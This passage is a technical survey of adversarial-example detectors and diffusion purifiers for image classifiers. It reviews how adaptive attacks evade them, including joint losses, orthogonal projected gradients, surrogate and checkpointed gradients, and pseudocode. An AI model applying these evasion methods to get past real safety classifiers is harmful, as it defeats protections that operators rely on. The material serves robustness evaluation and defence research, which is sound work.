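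The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, summarises each class by the mean μ_c of its features. It also uses a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, a deviation of 1 in the first adds 100 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 0.25. The detector computes such distances at several layers, and a small trained model combines them.

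Both methods can fail because they assume that adversarial examples have atypical features, and an attack that pushes an image firmly into a wrong class may give it features very typical of that class. Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time, so Feinman's detector could not work on that dataset even against an attacker who didn't know about it.

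### Reconstruction error

MagNet's detectors, like its reformer, use autoencoders trained only on normal images. The simplest detector measures the reconstruction error, ‖x − ae(x)‖, which tends to be large for unusual inputs.

A very small perturbation may hardly change the reconstruction error. Meng and Chen therefore added a detector that compares the classifier's output probabilities for x with those for its reconstruction, ae(x). If reconstruction removes part of an attack, the two sets of probabilities should differ. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through both the reconstruction error and this comparison, and the attack on MagNet described earlier got past its detectors and its cleaning step with a single perturbation.

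### Thresholds and base rates

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate requires many clean images. With 1,000, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the single most extreme image.

Even 5% is a high rate when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is adversarial. Its detector catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

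| | Received | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged images, or 1.9%, are adversarial. In general, if a share p of inputs is adversarial, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial is

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR is the true-positive rate (the share of attacks caught) and FPR is the false-positive rate. For half of the flagged images to be adversarial in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. With the rates that Carlini and Wagner measured for Metzen's detector, 81% and 28%, only about 1 flagged image in 350 would be adversarial.

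Whether 1.9% is good enough depends on what the service does with flagged images. If it refuses them, it turns away almost 5,000 legitimate images to stop 95 attacks. If it sends them for a check that takes more resources, the detector has cut the number of images needing that check by 95% while still flagging most of the attacks. The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers that guard language models.

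Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, because accuracy alone can be misleading. In the example above, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. But the AUC covers every threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use.

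### Attacking the classifier and detector together

An adaptive attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) accordingly defines a system as robust on a clean image x if it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within distance ε of x. Requiring the system to accept x rules out a detector that rejects everything.

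The obvious attack combines the two aims into one loss:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is low when the classifier assigns x′ to the attacker's chosen class, g is the detector's score, and λ sets the weight on evading the detector. PGD or another gradient attack can then minimise the sum.

Carlini and Wagner also combined the classifier and detector into one network by adding a class for rejection. The ordinary classes keep the classifier's raw scores, and the rejection class scores (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x), where max Z(x) is the highest ordinary score and D(x) is the detector's output, positive for "adversarial". If the highest ordinary score is 10, rejection wins with a score of 12 when D(x) = 0.2 and loses with a score of 8 when D(x) = −0.2. An attacker who gets the combined network to output the chosen wrong class has therefore fooled both models.

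They tested ten detection methods from seven papers, and the table gives results for five. The distances are the average ℓ2 lengths of the changes the attack needed, first for the classifier alone and then with the detector in place.

| Detector | Dataset | Caught when the attack ignored it | Distance without → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
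| Second network on the pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Second network on internal layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| Feature density (Feinman) | MNIST | Most | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The joint attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images for the detectors where Carlini and Wagner report a success rate. On MNIST, evading the two Feinman detectors required changes large enough for people to begin to notice, but on CIFAR-10 the changes were imperceptible for every detector.

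A joint attack can easily fail because its loss is hard to optimize, even when a different attack would beat the detector. This happened with the dropout detector, which runs the classifier 30 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and flags inputs whose outputs vary a lot. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it through the extra-class method, it still caught 60% of adversarial examples. The uncertainty score depended on the classifier's probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting of the loss worked well. They then attacked many fixed versions of the network at once, looking for a change that made all of them give the same wrong answer and so kept the uncertainty low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Dropout was still the most effective of the ten defences, raising the distance between original and adversarial images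 on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1.

Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. It used principal component analysis, which expresses images as combinations of patterns, and adversarial images contained more of the rarest patterns. These patterns consisted mostly of pixels near the border, which are almost always black in MNIST, and the attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged, and the difference did not appear on CIFAR-10.

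Hiding the detector's weights helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the data and attacked the first. The resulting adversarial examples also got past the second copy 84% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 28% larger.

### Orthogonal gradients

A fixed λ can waste much of the attacker's budget, because the attack may keep lowering a detector score that is already far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this perturbation waste. The best λ can also change during the search, so even careful tuning may not find one that works throughout.

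Their selective attack drops λ. At each step it checks whether the classifier already outputs the target class. If it does not, the step works on the classifier alone, and otherwise on the detector alone. These steps can undo one another when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so they also designed an orthogonal version. Let a be the direction that moves the classifier towards the target class and b the direction that lowers the detector's score. The steps are:

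- if the classifier does not yet output the target class: a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b
- if it does: b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a

Each formula removes the part of one direction that lies along the other. For example, in a two-pixel image with a = (3, 4) and b = (−1, 0), a step along a would raise the first pixel and therefore the detector's score. Here a·b = −3, so the orthogonal step is (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). This step still moves the classifier towards the target and, if it is small, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

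Bryniarski and colleagues tested both versions on four detectors that had been published at leading conferences and that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence plants hidden weaknesses in the classifier so that attacks leave a recognisable trace. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a copy that processes a transformed image. The steganalysis detector uses statistics of neighbouring pixels, which are also used to find hidden messages in pictures. The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen wrong class without being flagged, at a false-positive rate of 5%, using the better of the two new attacks.

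| Detector | Dataset | Original test, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, attack success rates ranged from 62% to 98% even when the detectors were so strict that they rejected half of all clean images. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the steganalysis detector with a small neural network in place of the original group of classifiers before attacking it, so that result applies less directly to the published design.

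Selective steps sometimes worked better than orthogonal steps. Against dense-layer analysis at ε = 0.01, selective steps succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 37% for orthogonal steps. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, since testing a future detector may require a different one.

### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

These failures are due to more than careless design. Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Detection is therefore as hard as robust classification, apart from the factor of two and the time the new classifier takes.

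The classifier receives a possibly altered image x̂ and works as follows:

1. Run the system with its detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The proof that this works starts with a clean image x with label y, on which the original system is robust at ε. The attacker changes x into x̂, with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2.

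- **The system accepts x̂.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the system must give it the label y.
- **The system rejects x̂.** The search is certain to find an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may instead find some other accepted image x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be y.

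The new classifier is right in both cases. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the original system's at ε, and its clean accuracy is no lower. For example, a system robust at 8/255 gives a classifier robust at 4/255. The attacker may raise a colour value from 100 to 104, and the search may then raise it to 108, which is still within the range where the system is reliable. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

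Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an image x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then get that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier always gives the correct label, a contradiction. The detector rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

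### What the reduction implies for published claims

Readers can use the proof to check claims about detectors. A claim of 90% robustness with rejection at 8/255 implies that a classifier, though a slow one, can reach 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors this way. For those whose papers gave only error rates, he estimated robust accuracy as at least 1 − FPR − FNR − R, where FNR is the share of attacks missed and R is the classifier's ordinary error rate. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier with robust accuracy well above the best available, though none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough.

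| CIFAR-10 detector | Claimed robustness with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density (Feinman) | At least 43% at ℓ2 2.7 | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | At least 75% at ℓ2 2.9 | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | At least 81% at ℓ∞ 20/255 | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | At least 66% at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 79% |

A detector from 2021 reportedly achieved at least 74% on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. That distance is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace the digit with another. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, which probably explains most of the excess.

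Passing this check doesn't make a claim true. The detector by Roth and colleagues, a statistical test on the classifier's scores, passes because it claimed less than the best classifiers could do, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had bypassed it in 2020, along with twelve other defences.

Failing the check does not prove a claim false either, because the search in step 2 is far too slow to run. For a CIFAR-10 photo and a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10^2931 images to search. A faster search might miss the accepted images, and the proof does not rule out a robust detector whose matching classifier is too slow to run. Tramèr's argument also assumes that extra computing time during classification does not add much robustness. He supports this by noting that adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training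 images, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computation. Diffusion purifiers also support this assumption, since they use far more computation than adversarially trained classifiers and are generally less robust under strong attacks.

The factor of two also leaves detectors an advantage. If the best classifier scores 79% at 4/255, a detector might reach 79% at 8/255, where classifiers do worse. Results with a mathematical guarantee fit this pattern closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. The proof only holds for distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, whose size designers usually measure by the number of neighbouring pixels.

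### Detectors of 2026

Later designers usually include an adaptive test, but these tests vary widely in strength. The table gives results for four detectors from 2026. A dash means the paper reports no comparable figure.

| Detector | Measure | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAD, ten images at a time | Attacked batches flagged | 100% | 81.8% |
| Response profiles, CIFAR-10 | AUC | 98.9–99.9% | 76.9–82.4% |
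| Response profiles, STL-10 | AUC | 98.0–99.5% | 81.4–86.0% |
| Signature-guided verifier, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | AUC | – | 79% |
| GraphRectify, three datasets | AUC | – | 87.7% |

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids Tramèr's reduction by judging batches instead of single images. It compares each incoming batch with a reference set of clean images, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. One statistic measures whether the features are more or less spread out than usual. The other measures how the features respond when slight random noise is added to each image. To set the threshold, USAD pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and recomputes the combined statistic each time. If the batch is clean, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its statistic lands in the top 5% no more than 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the reference set matches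 normal traffic. Otherwise, a harmless change, such as a new type of camera, might set off the alarm.

In the adaptive test, PGD raised the classifier's loss while lowering USAD's statistic. Detection fell from 100% to 81.8% with ten images per batch but stayed at 100% with thirty. With the spread statistic alone, detection fell from 100% to 18.6%, so most of the resistance came from combining the two statistics. The attack budget was 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, and an attacker with the full budget could only do better. An attacker can also hide among ordinary users. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, USAD flagged only 35% of batches, even under ordinary PGD. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that can trigger other checks, and it suits that role better than stopping single attacks. If 1 in 1,000 images were an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 would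 contain none.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a text. The detector scores each image against 70 general prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It condenses the scores into 43 numbers, including measures of how stable the scores are when the image is slightly blurred or shifted, and a small network uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial. The stability measures helped most, but they require encoding each image four times, so the detector takes 29 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 for a simple confidence check.

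Under attacks that took the detector into account, its AUC fell by 12 to 23 points on the same datasets and type of model. It was still higher than that of the Mahalanobis detector, which scored 64% to 74% on CIFAR-10. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report the loss, weighting or number of steps in these adaptive attacks, so readers can't tell how close the attacks came to the worst case. The figures are best read as loose upper bounds on worst-case AUC.

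The signature-guided verifier has a better-documented test. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a verifier. If the classifier labels an image "cat" but the verifier gives that label a low probability, the system rejects the image. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images. During training, a joint attack creates images that fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and have internal activations ("signatures") like those of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier.

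At 8/255, joint attacks with 80 steps got past the verifier 51% to 57% of the time on three datasets. The same kind of attack got past simpler detectors, including a version of the Mahalanobis detector, 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the gain came from training on joint attacks, since without that training attackers got past the verifier 99.8% of the time. Leaving out the signatures lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, but it also lowered the verifier's clean accuracy.

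The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier and, like other such classifiers, is vulnerable to kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, six times the usual one, attackers bypassed it about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The whole system is not especially robust even under ℓ∞ attacks. The classifier is right on 93% of clean CIFAR-10 photos, and the attacks beat both models on about 57% of those, so the system withstands attack on roughly 40% of all the photos. The adversarially trained network in the DiffPure comparison scored 65% at the same budget without rejecting anything, though it was larger. The attacks on the verifier were targeted, so an untargeted attack might lower the 40% further.

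A detector that uses a classifier's internal features stops working when the classifier's owner replaces it with a new one. To address this, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) converts features from four stages of the classifier into the nodes of a small graph and trains a detector on the relations between them. When the classifier changes, the method keeps the graph detector and trains only a small adapter that makes the new features resemble the old ones. Across three datasets, the adapted detector had an AUC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better. The adapted detector also requires running the old classifier alongside the new one.

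The attacks on GraphRectify used a weighted sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector, with equal, fixed weights. The detector's AUC was 83.6% against the one-step attack, 87.4% after 20 steps, 88.5% after 40 and 91.2% after 100. The attacks differed in other ways too, but a one-step attack that does better than longer ones is a warning sign of a faulty test. Perturbation waste is a likely cause, because the loss for fooling the classifier can keep growing long after the classifier gives a wrong answer. Selective or orthogonal steps would avoid this and would probably lower the average AUC of 87.7%.

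## Attacking a purifier with correct gradients

Attackers get past most detectors by following the gradient of the detector and classifier together. The same approach should work on a purifier, but a diffusion purifier runs its network about a hundred times per image, and computing an ordinary gradient through all those runs takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Testers at first used approximate gradients, which made diffusion purifiers look much more robust than they are. Attacks with better gradients lower DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 70.64% its designers measured to about 45%.

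### Why the gradient takes so much memory

With t* = 0.1, DiffPure adds noise in one jump and then takes 100 denoising steps. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image is a product with one factor for each step:

∇ₓL = √α(t\*) · J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J₁₀₀ᵀ · ∇L(x̂)

Here x̂ is the purified image and ∇L(x̂) is the classifier's gradient at that image. Jₖ is the Jacobian of step k, a table of how much each of the 3,072 output values changes with each of the 3,072 input values. DiffPure's update rule gives

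Jₖ = (1 + ½βh) I + βh · ∂s/∂x

where I is the identity matrix and s the score model. The noise added in a step does not depend on the image, so it drops out.

Software starts with ∇L(x̂) and applies one Jacobian at a time by working backwards through the layers of the score network, so it never writes out these tables. This requires the activations, the intermediate results inside the network, from the step's forward run. Ordinary gradient computation keeps the activations of all 100 runs, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. On a 16-gigabyte processor, Du and colleagues ran out of memory beyond 150 Langevin steps for a single photo, but the energy-based purifier they were testing takes 1,500.

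### BPDA leaves the purifier out

BPDA avoids the problem by treating every Jacobian as the identity, so it uses the classifier's gradient at the purified image as the gradient at the input. This works if the purifier leaves small changes mostly intact, but fails if it removes some and keeps others.

Suppose a purifier replaces both pixels of a two-pixel image with their average, and the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image is (3, −1). BPDA raises the first pixel by 8 levels and lowers the second by 8. The average stays the same, so the purifier's output and the loss don't change. The exact gradient through the purifier is (1, 1), because each input pixel contributes half its value to both outputs. Following it raises both pixels by 8, which raises both outputs by 8 and the loss by about 3 × 8 − 1 × 8 = 16.

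Diffusion purifiers are selective in a similar way, and BPDA is a weak attack on them. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA with EOT, only about nine points below its clean accuracy. They also tested Yoon's purifier, which takes at most eight steps, few enough for ordinary gradients. Its accuracy was 66.91% under BPDA and 33.48% with exact gradients. DISCO, a purifier that estimates each pixel's clean colour in one pass, fell from 47.18% to zero.

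### The adjoint method retraces the path

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. A solver starts from the purified image and retraces the purifier's path back to t*. It updates the classifier's gradient using the derivative of the reverse equation at each retraced image.

The method is exact for a perfect solver, but a real solver takes finite steps and does not return along exactly the same path. For example, if a quantity shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, a solver with a step of 0.1 takes it from 1 to 0.9. Stepping back from 0.9 with the same rule adds 0.09 and gives 0.99. Over many steps, the retraced images drift away from the ones the solver first produced, so the method computes derivatives at the wrong images. The score changes most steeply when little noise is left, so the drift is probably worst near the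 end of denoising, where the retracing begins.

Lee and Kim isolated this error by testing a deterministic version of DiffPure, using only ten denoising steps so that they could compute ordinary gradients for comparison. Accuracy under attack was 35.96% with ordinary gradients and 70.47% with the adjoint method. Because this version was deterministic, randomness did not cause the gap. The coarse steps may have made the adjoint method perform worse than usual, since Nie and colleagues had recorded 39.86% for their own deterministic version under AutoAttack.

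An attack that uses inaccurate gradients can make a defence appear to help when it actually lowers accuracy. SODEF, which adds a block based on a differential equation to an existing classifier, seemed to raise accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method. With exact gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, lower than for the classifier alone.

### The surrogate process uses a shorter purifier

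Lee and Kim replaced the long purifier with a shorter one while building the attack. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so a purifier with 20 steps behaves much like one with 100, and its gradient fits in memory. The procedure is:

1. Noise the current image to t* as usual.
2. Denoise it in steps of 0.005 instead of 0.001, keeping all activations.
3. Compute the ordinary gradient through these 20 steps and take a PGD step.
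4. After the last PGD step, test the image on the real purifier with 100 steps.

The gradient is exact for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the purifier being attacked. With 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when Lee and Kim ran the same attack with the adjoint method. A coarser surrogate weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 50.12% with ten surrogate steps and 62.93% with four.

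A purifier with several rounds of noising and denoising gives the attacker more ways to shorten it. Lee and Kim designed one with eight rounds and attacked it using six shortened versions, or surrogates. Measured accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 62.7%, and the surrogate with the most steps did not give the lowest figure. Testing with only one surrogate could have overstated the purifier's robustness by nearly seven percentage points.

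Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than PGD, as *ADBM* did. When both attacks used the same kind of surrogate gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 17 points more than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing diffusion purifiers against PGD with EOT, using exact gradients where memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise.

### DiffAttack: segments and extra losses

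Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, considered memory only part of the difficulty. A purifier with a hundred steps amounts to a network of thousands of layers, and a gradient that starts at the classifier might vanish or explode before it reaches the input. They therefore added a loss that acts at many points along the way:

L = L_cls + λ · E[w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

L_cls is the usual classification loss. xₜ is the image at noise level t while the purifier adds noise, x′ₜ is the image at the same level while it removes noise, and d is a distance. The weights w(t) and λ balance the terms. Raising the second term pushes the denoised images away from the noised ones they should resemble. Kang and colleagues proved a bound that links a large gap between these images to errors in the score model. The attack was strongest when the loss was applied at time steps spread over the whole process,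 and weaker when it was applied only near the beginning or end.

One attack saved memory by storing the images between steps and computing the gradient one segment at a time, rebuilding each segment when needed. Its memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while the ordinary method could not reach 30 steps on the same processor.

Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack cut DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. But according to Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues, DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure, and used segments only for purifiers with discrete steps. The extra loss may have made up for poor gradients. When Kassis and colleagues combined that loss with exact gradients, it left DiffPure's majority-vote score on CIFAR-10 unchanged and made the attack weaker on ImageNet.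 Vanishing gradients therefore probably were not what protected DiffPure.

### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing stores the image after each denoising step and throws away the network's activations. On the way back, it reruns one step at a time to recover the activations that step needs. In pseudocode, for one run of a purifier with K steps:

```
# Forward: run the purifier and keep only the images
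noise[0..K] = fresh random numbers
state[0] = sqrt(alpha) * x + sqrt(1 - alpha) * noise[0]
for k = 1 to K:
    state[k] = denoise(state[k-1], time[k], noise[k])

# Backward: rebuild one step at a time
g = gradient of the classifier's loss at state[K]
for k = K down to 1:
    start recording activations
    out = denoise(state[k-1], time[k], noise[k])
    g = gradient of sum(out * g) with respect to state[k-1],
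        treating the old g as a constant
    discard the recording
return sqrt(alpha) * g
```

The line with the sum multiplies the step's output by the old gradient and adds up the products. Differentiating that sum with respect to the step's input gives Jₖᵀg, which applies the next Jacobian in the chain rule. The result is the same gradient that ordinary backpropagation would give with unlimited memory. It is exact only for that one run, so an attacker still has to average gradients over several runs with different noise.

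For a CIFAR-10 photo, the 100 stored images take about 1.2 megabytes. The attack keeps the activations of only one step in memory at a time, but requires one extra forward run. When Du and colleagues tested checkpointing on the energy-based purifier, it doubled the time and kept memory use constant.

Kassis and colleagues also run the EOT samples in parallel. On an A100 processor, a gradient averaged over one or ten samples takes about 17 seconds, and one averaged over 128 takes 53 seconds. Computing the 128 samples one after another would take about 36 minutes.

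### Five faults in earlier attacks

Checkpointing is simple on paper but easy to get wrong in code. *DiffBreak* lists five faults in earlier attacks, four of which corrupt the gradient itself:

- **Too few runs per step.** Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 runs. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for the same photo and measured how far the results disagreed. The disagreement kept falling until each average covered about 64 runs.
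- **Rounded times.** torchsde, a widely used solver for random differential equations, stores time in a different number format from ordinary code. If the backward pass does not use the same format, it calls the score model at slightly different times from the forward pass. At t* = 0.1, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.
- **Randomness that does not repeat.** The backward pass should use the same noise as the forward pass. This hardly matters for DiffPure, where the noise drops out of the Jacobian, but a guided purifier may use random numbers to compute its guidance. Graphics software can also choose a different calculation routine on the second run. That caused a relative error of only 0.007%, which vanished when they forced the software to repeat its choice.
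- **Missing guidance gradients.** Guidance gives the input a direct effect on every denoising step, but simple checkpointing follows only the path through the starting image. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attack also needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless told otherwise. The error from leaving out these paths was far larger than the true gradient.
- **A mismatched surrogate.** DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, ran the purifier forwards with small steps but computed the gradient as if it had taken larger ones. At DiffHammer's settings, this error too was about as large as the gradient.

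Gradient error was measured on only one CIFAR-10 photo, so the results show that the faults can be serious but not how much each one inflated published scores. The evidence is clearest for guidance. When the gradient included all the paths, GDMP's accuracy after one purification was 19.53%, compared with 24.06% under Lee and Kim's surrogate. The accuracy of MimicDiffusion, which depends on the input only through guidance, fell from 92.67% to 25.78% even when the defender took a majority vote over 128 runs.

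### DiffPure's score under each attack

All rows below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, t* = 0.1 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Testers purified each finished adversarial image once, then counted how many the classifier still labeled correctly.

| Gradient | Source | Attack | Test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Lee and Kim | 100 steps, 20 runs each | 512 | 81.45% |
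| Adjoint | Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs each | 512 | 74.38% |
| Adjoint | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, 20 runs per step | 512 | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack | Kang and colleagues | Extra losses along the path | Probably 128 | 46.88% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs each | 512 | 46.84% |
| Checkpointing | Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 runs each | 256 | 48.05% |
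| Checkpointing | Du and colleagues | AutoAttack's version of PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs each | 510 | 45.69% |
| Checkpointing | Du and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs each | 510 | 43.53% |

The sample size for DiffAttack is an inference from its robust accuracies, which are all multiples of 1/128.

The last five figures are too close to rank. A score near 46% has a standard error of about two points on 510 images, three on 256 and more than four on 128. The difference between DiffAttack's 46.88% and Kassis and colleagues' 48.05% would be three images out of 256. The gap between these five figures and the two adjoint results is far too large to be due to chance.

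DiffAttack's accuracy figure may also understate accuracy after a single purification. Du and colleagues reran its code, saved the finished images and purified each one again, which gave an accuracy of 55.49%. Because purification is random, an image can be misclassified after one purification during the attack and classified correctly after the next. A tester who counts the first misclassification as a successful attack therefore overstates the attack's strength.

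Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.05% with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues got, also using checkpointing, and attribute the 14-point difference to faults in the earlier gradients. But other earlier results were lower than 62.11%. Lee and Kim reported 46.84% in 2023, though *DiffBreak* lists it as 48.28%, which is the mean plus one standard deviation. The tests in *ADBM* had also reached 45.83%.

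The 14 points cannot all be attributed to the gradient corrections either, because Kassis and colleagues also averaged far more runs per step. Their second test was closer to a like-for-like comparison. It used only ten runs per step and counted an image as lost if any of 20 purifications failed. Their score was still 25 points lower than Liu and colleagues' score, which suggests that the corrections matter.

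Against DiffPure itself, exact gradients have improved little on the surrogate. In Du and colleagues' comparison, accuracy fell to 50.39% with the surrogate and 43.53% with exact gradients, although the surrogate test started from a lower clean accuracy. The surrogate took about 4 minutes per image and exact gradients took 18. The adjoint method took 23 minutes and was the least effective of the three.

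The results are less settled for ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% with the adjoint method. Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with exact gradients, while Kang and colleagues had reported 64.06%. Rerunning the purifier on DiffAttack's images might raise the 64.06%, as it raised the ℓ∞ figure, but nobody seems to have checked.

### ImageNet

Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with 50 PGD steps, 20 runs per step and a budget of 4/255. After one purification, accuracy was 24% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 33% with a WideResNet-50-2. Averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications gave 22% and 34%. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39% for these classifiers.

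The test used only 100 photos, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The photos also seem easier than average, because clean accuracy with the purifier was 75% and 82% on them, compared with 67.79% and 71.16% in the original test. Accuracy under attack would probably be even lower on a typical sample.

### The energy-based purifier

Gradient quality also matters for energy-based purifiers. Hill and colleagues reported 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT for their purifier, which runs 1,500 Langevin steps. Du and colleagues used exact gradients to reduce the accuracy of an energy-based purifier to 6.08% when averaging over 50 purifications, or about 8% with a single purification.

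These two figures belong to different models. One Langevin step moves the image along the gradient of the energy U, so its Jacobian contains the second derivative:

J = I − (η²/2) · ∇²U

The original energy network uses leaky ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and J is the identity. The purifier's exact gradient is therefore the same as the BPDA gradient and contains no information about how the purifier responds to a change in the image. Checkpointing does not help, because it recovers this same gradient.

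Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy model with the same design but smooth units. Under BPDA it scored 49.80%, close to the 53.50% they measured for the original model. An attack with full gradients reduced the new model's score to 6.08%. The fair comparison is between the two scores for the smooth model, a drop of almost 44 points.

The original model is probably about as weak as the smooth one, since the two differ only in their activation functions and behaved alike under BPDA. An attacker could test this by using the smooth model to compute gradients for the original, or by building adversarial examples on the smooth model and trying them on the original. Du and colleagues report neither test. DiffPure does not have this problem, because its score network has smooth activation functions and differentiating the purifier takes only first derivatives of that network.

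### Does the attack steer the score model?

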